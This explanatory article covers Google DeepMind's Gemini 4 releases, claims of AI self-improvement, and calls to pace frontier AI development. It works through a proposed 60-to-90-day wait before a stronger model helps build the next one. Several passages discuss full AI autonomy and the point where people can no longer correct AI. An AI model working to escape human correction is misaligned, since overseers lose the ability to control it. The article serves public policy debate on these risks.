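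Google has been late with safety documents before. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). When a six-page model card appeared some weeks later, Fortune reported that Google called the charge "inaccurate". Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, described the card's safety information as "meager". Argon's safety document is a big improvement, with 217 pages and a date in the same month as the model's release.

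### Calls to slow down

Many people in the industry think a company's own oversight isn't enough. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is about the same kind of work as Kavukcuoglu's claims, but it came out eight days before he took over, so it isn't a response to them.

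In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the labs. The law would also allow the government to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause in AI development.

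Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's September call, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Hassabis was by then Google DeepMind's chair. Two months later, the lab's new head credited self-improvement for faster releases. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want a rule that slows every lab and still compete hard until it exists. Hassabis's support for the September call doesn't mean he accepts the wait Amodei proposed in November.

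David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported. The term describes rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to control. Large labs can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than new competitors can. Anthropic also had the top-ranked model in November, so a rule that slowed everyone could help it stay ahead. But a wait would hold back the leading labs most, because they have the strongest models to use in their research. Amodei could be right about the danger even if his company would benefit from the rule.

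Google has its own financial reasons to keep going, since waiting would be expensive for a company that has bet on self-improvement. Sekhon, the lab's strategy chief, admitted that current revenue can't justify the industry's bet, according to The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for*.

Few people seem to have responded directly to Kavukcuoglu's interview. Most coverage repeated his pledge without asking an outside expert whether it was enough. Faisal's article on the podcast was more sceptical, calling Google's approach a bet that visible reasoning "is enough to keep humans in charge". Eight days after the interview, The Week's *AI without humans* (2026) suggested that AI may soon not need oversight, though Kavukcuoglu had said full self-improvement was still far away.

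The strongest criticism came earlier, in September, when a physics professor called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity" in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). Kavukcuoglu's pledge also rules out full autonomy, so the practical disagreement is about how much work Google can hand over before people can no longer correct it.

### What a 60-to-90-day wait would have meant

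Argon probably could not have helped build any of the other Gemini 4 models under Amodei's proposed waiting period. The exact dates depend on when that period starts.

| Start of the wait | Argon could help after 60 days | Argon could help after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September, when Google announced Argon | 29 November | 29 December |
| 13 October, when Google released it to developers and subscribers | 12 December | 11 January 2027 |

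Neon, the last of the four, came out on 18 November. If the wait had started when Google finished training Argon, the dates would have been earlier, but Kavukcuoglu said in September that Gemini 4 was in early post-training. Even a version finished on 1 September would have had to wait until 31 October, three days after Google announced Carbon.

The proposal wouldn't necessarily have stopped four releases in five weeks, because it limits how a lab uses a model in its research but still lets the lab sell it. Google could have made the later models with help from people and the older Gemini 3 models, and released them when they were ready. If each of the four had been a much stronger model that helped to build the next, three waits in a row would have taken 180 to 270 days, compared with the 36 days the releases actually took.

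It is also unclear whether the wait would have applied. Argon was much stronger than Google's earlier models, by an estimated 15 to 20 points on Artificial Analysis' index, but weaker overall than GPT-6 Astra, which had come out four weeks before Google announced Argon. A rule that compared each model with the lab's previous best would have covered Argon, while one that compared it with the best in the industry might not have. It is harder to say whether Carbon's nine-point gain would count, and Neon's one-point gain almost certainly would not.

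A law would also have to define "help to build". If Argon writes the training code for Carbon, it is clearly helping. If Google's engineers take Argon's parameters and train them further, the result may be a new model, but Argon has done none of the work. Google has said too little about how it made Carbon to show which of these happened, or whether both did. The rule would be hard to enforce without people inside the lab, because outsiders can't see which model wrote a piece of code.

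The cost of waiting depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. While it waits, a lab can keep working with its older models. If the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one does, a wait of W days costs the lab:

lost work = W × (s − 1)

A lab that waits 90 days before using a new model for research would lose nine days of work at the old speed if the model makes research 1.1 times as fast, and 90 days if it makes research twice as fast. Google would lose little by waiting if its safety report is right that AI has not significantly sped up its research. If Kavukcuoglu is right about self-improvement, Google would lose a lot, but the case for checking each new model before it works on the next would also be much stronger.
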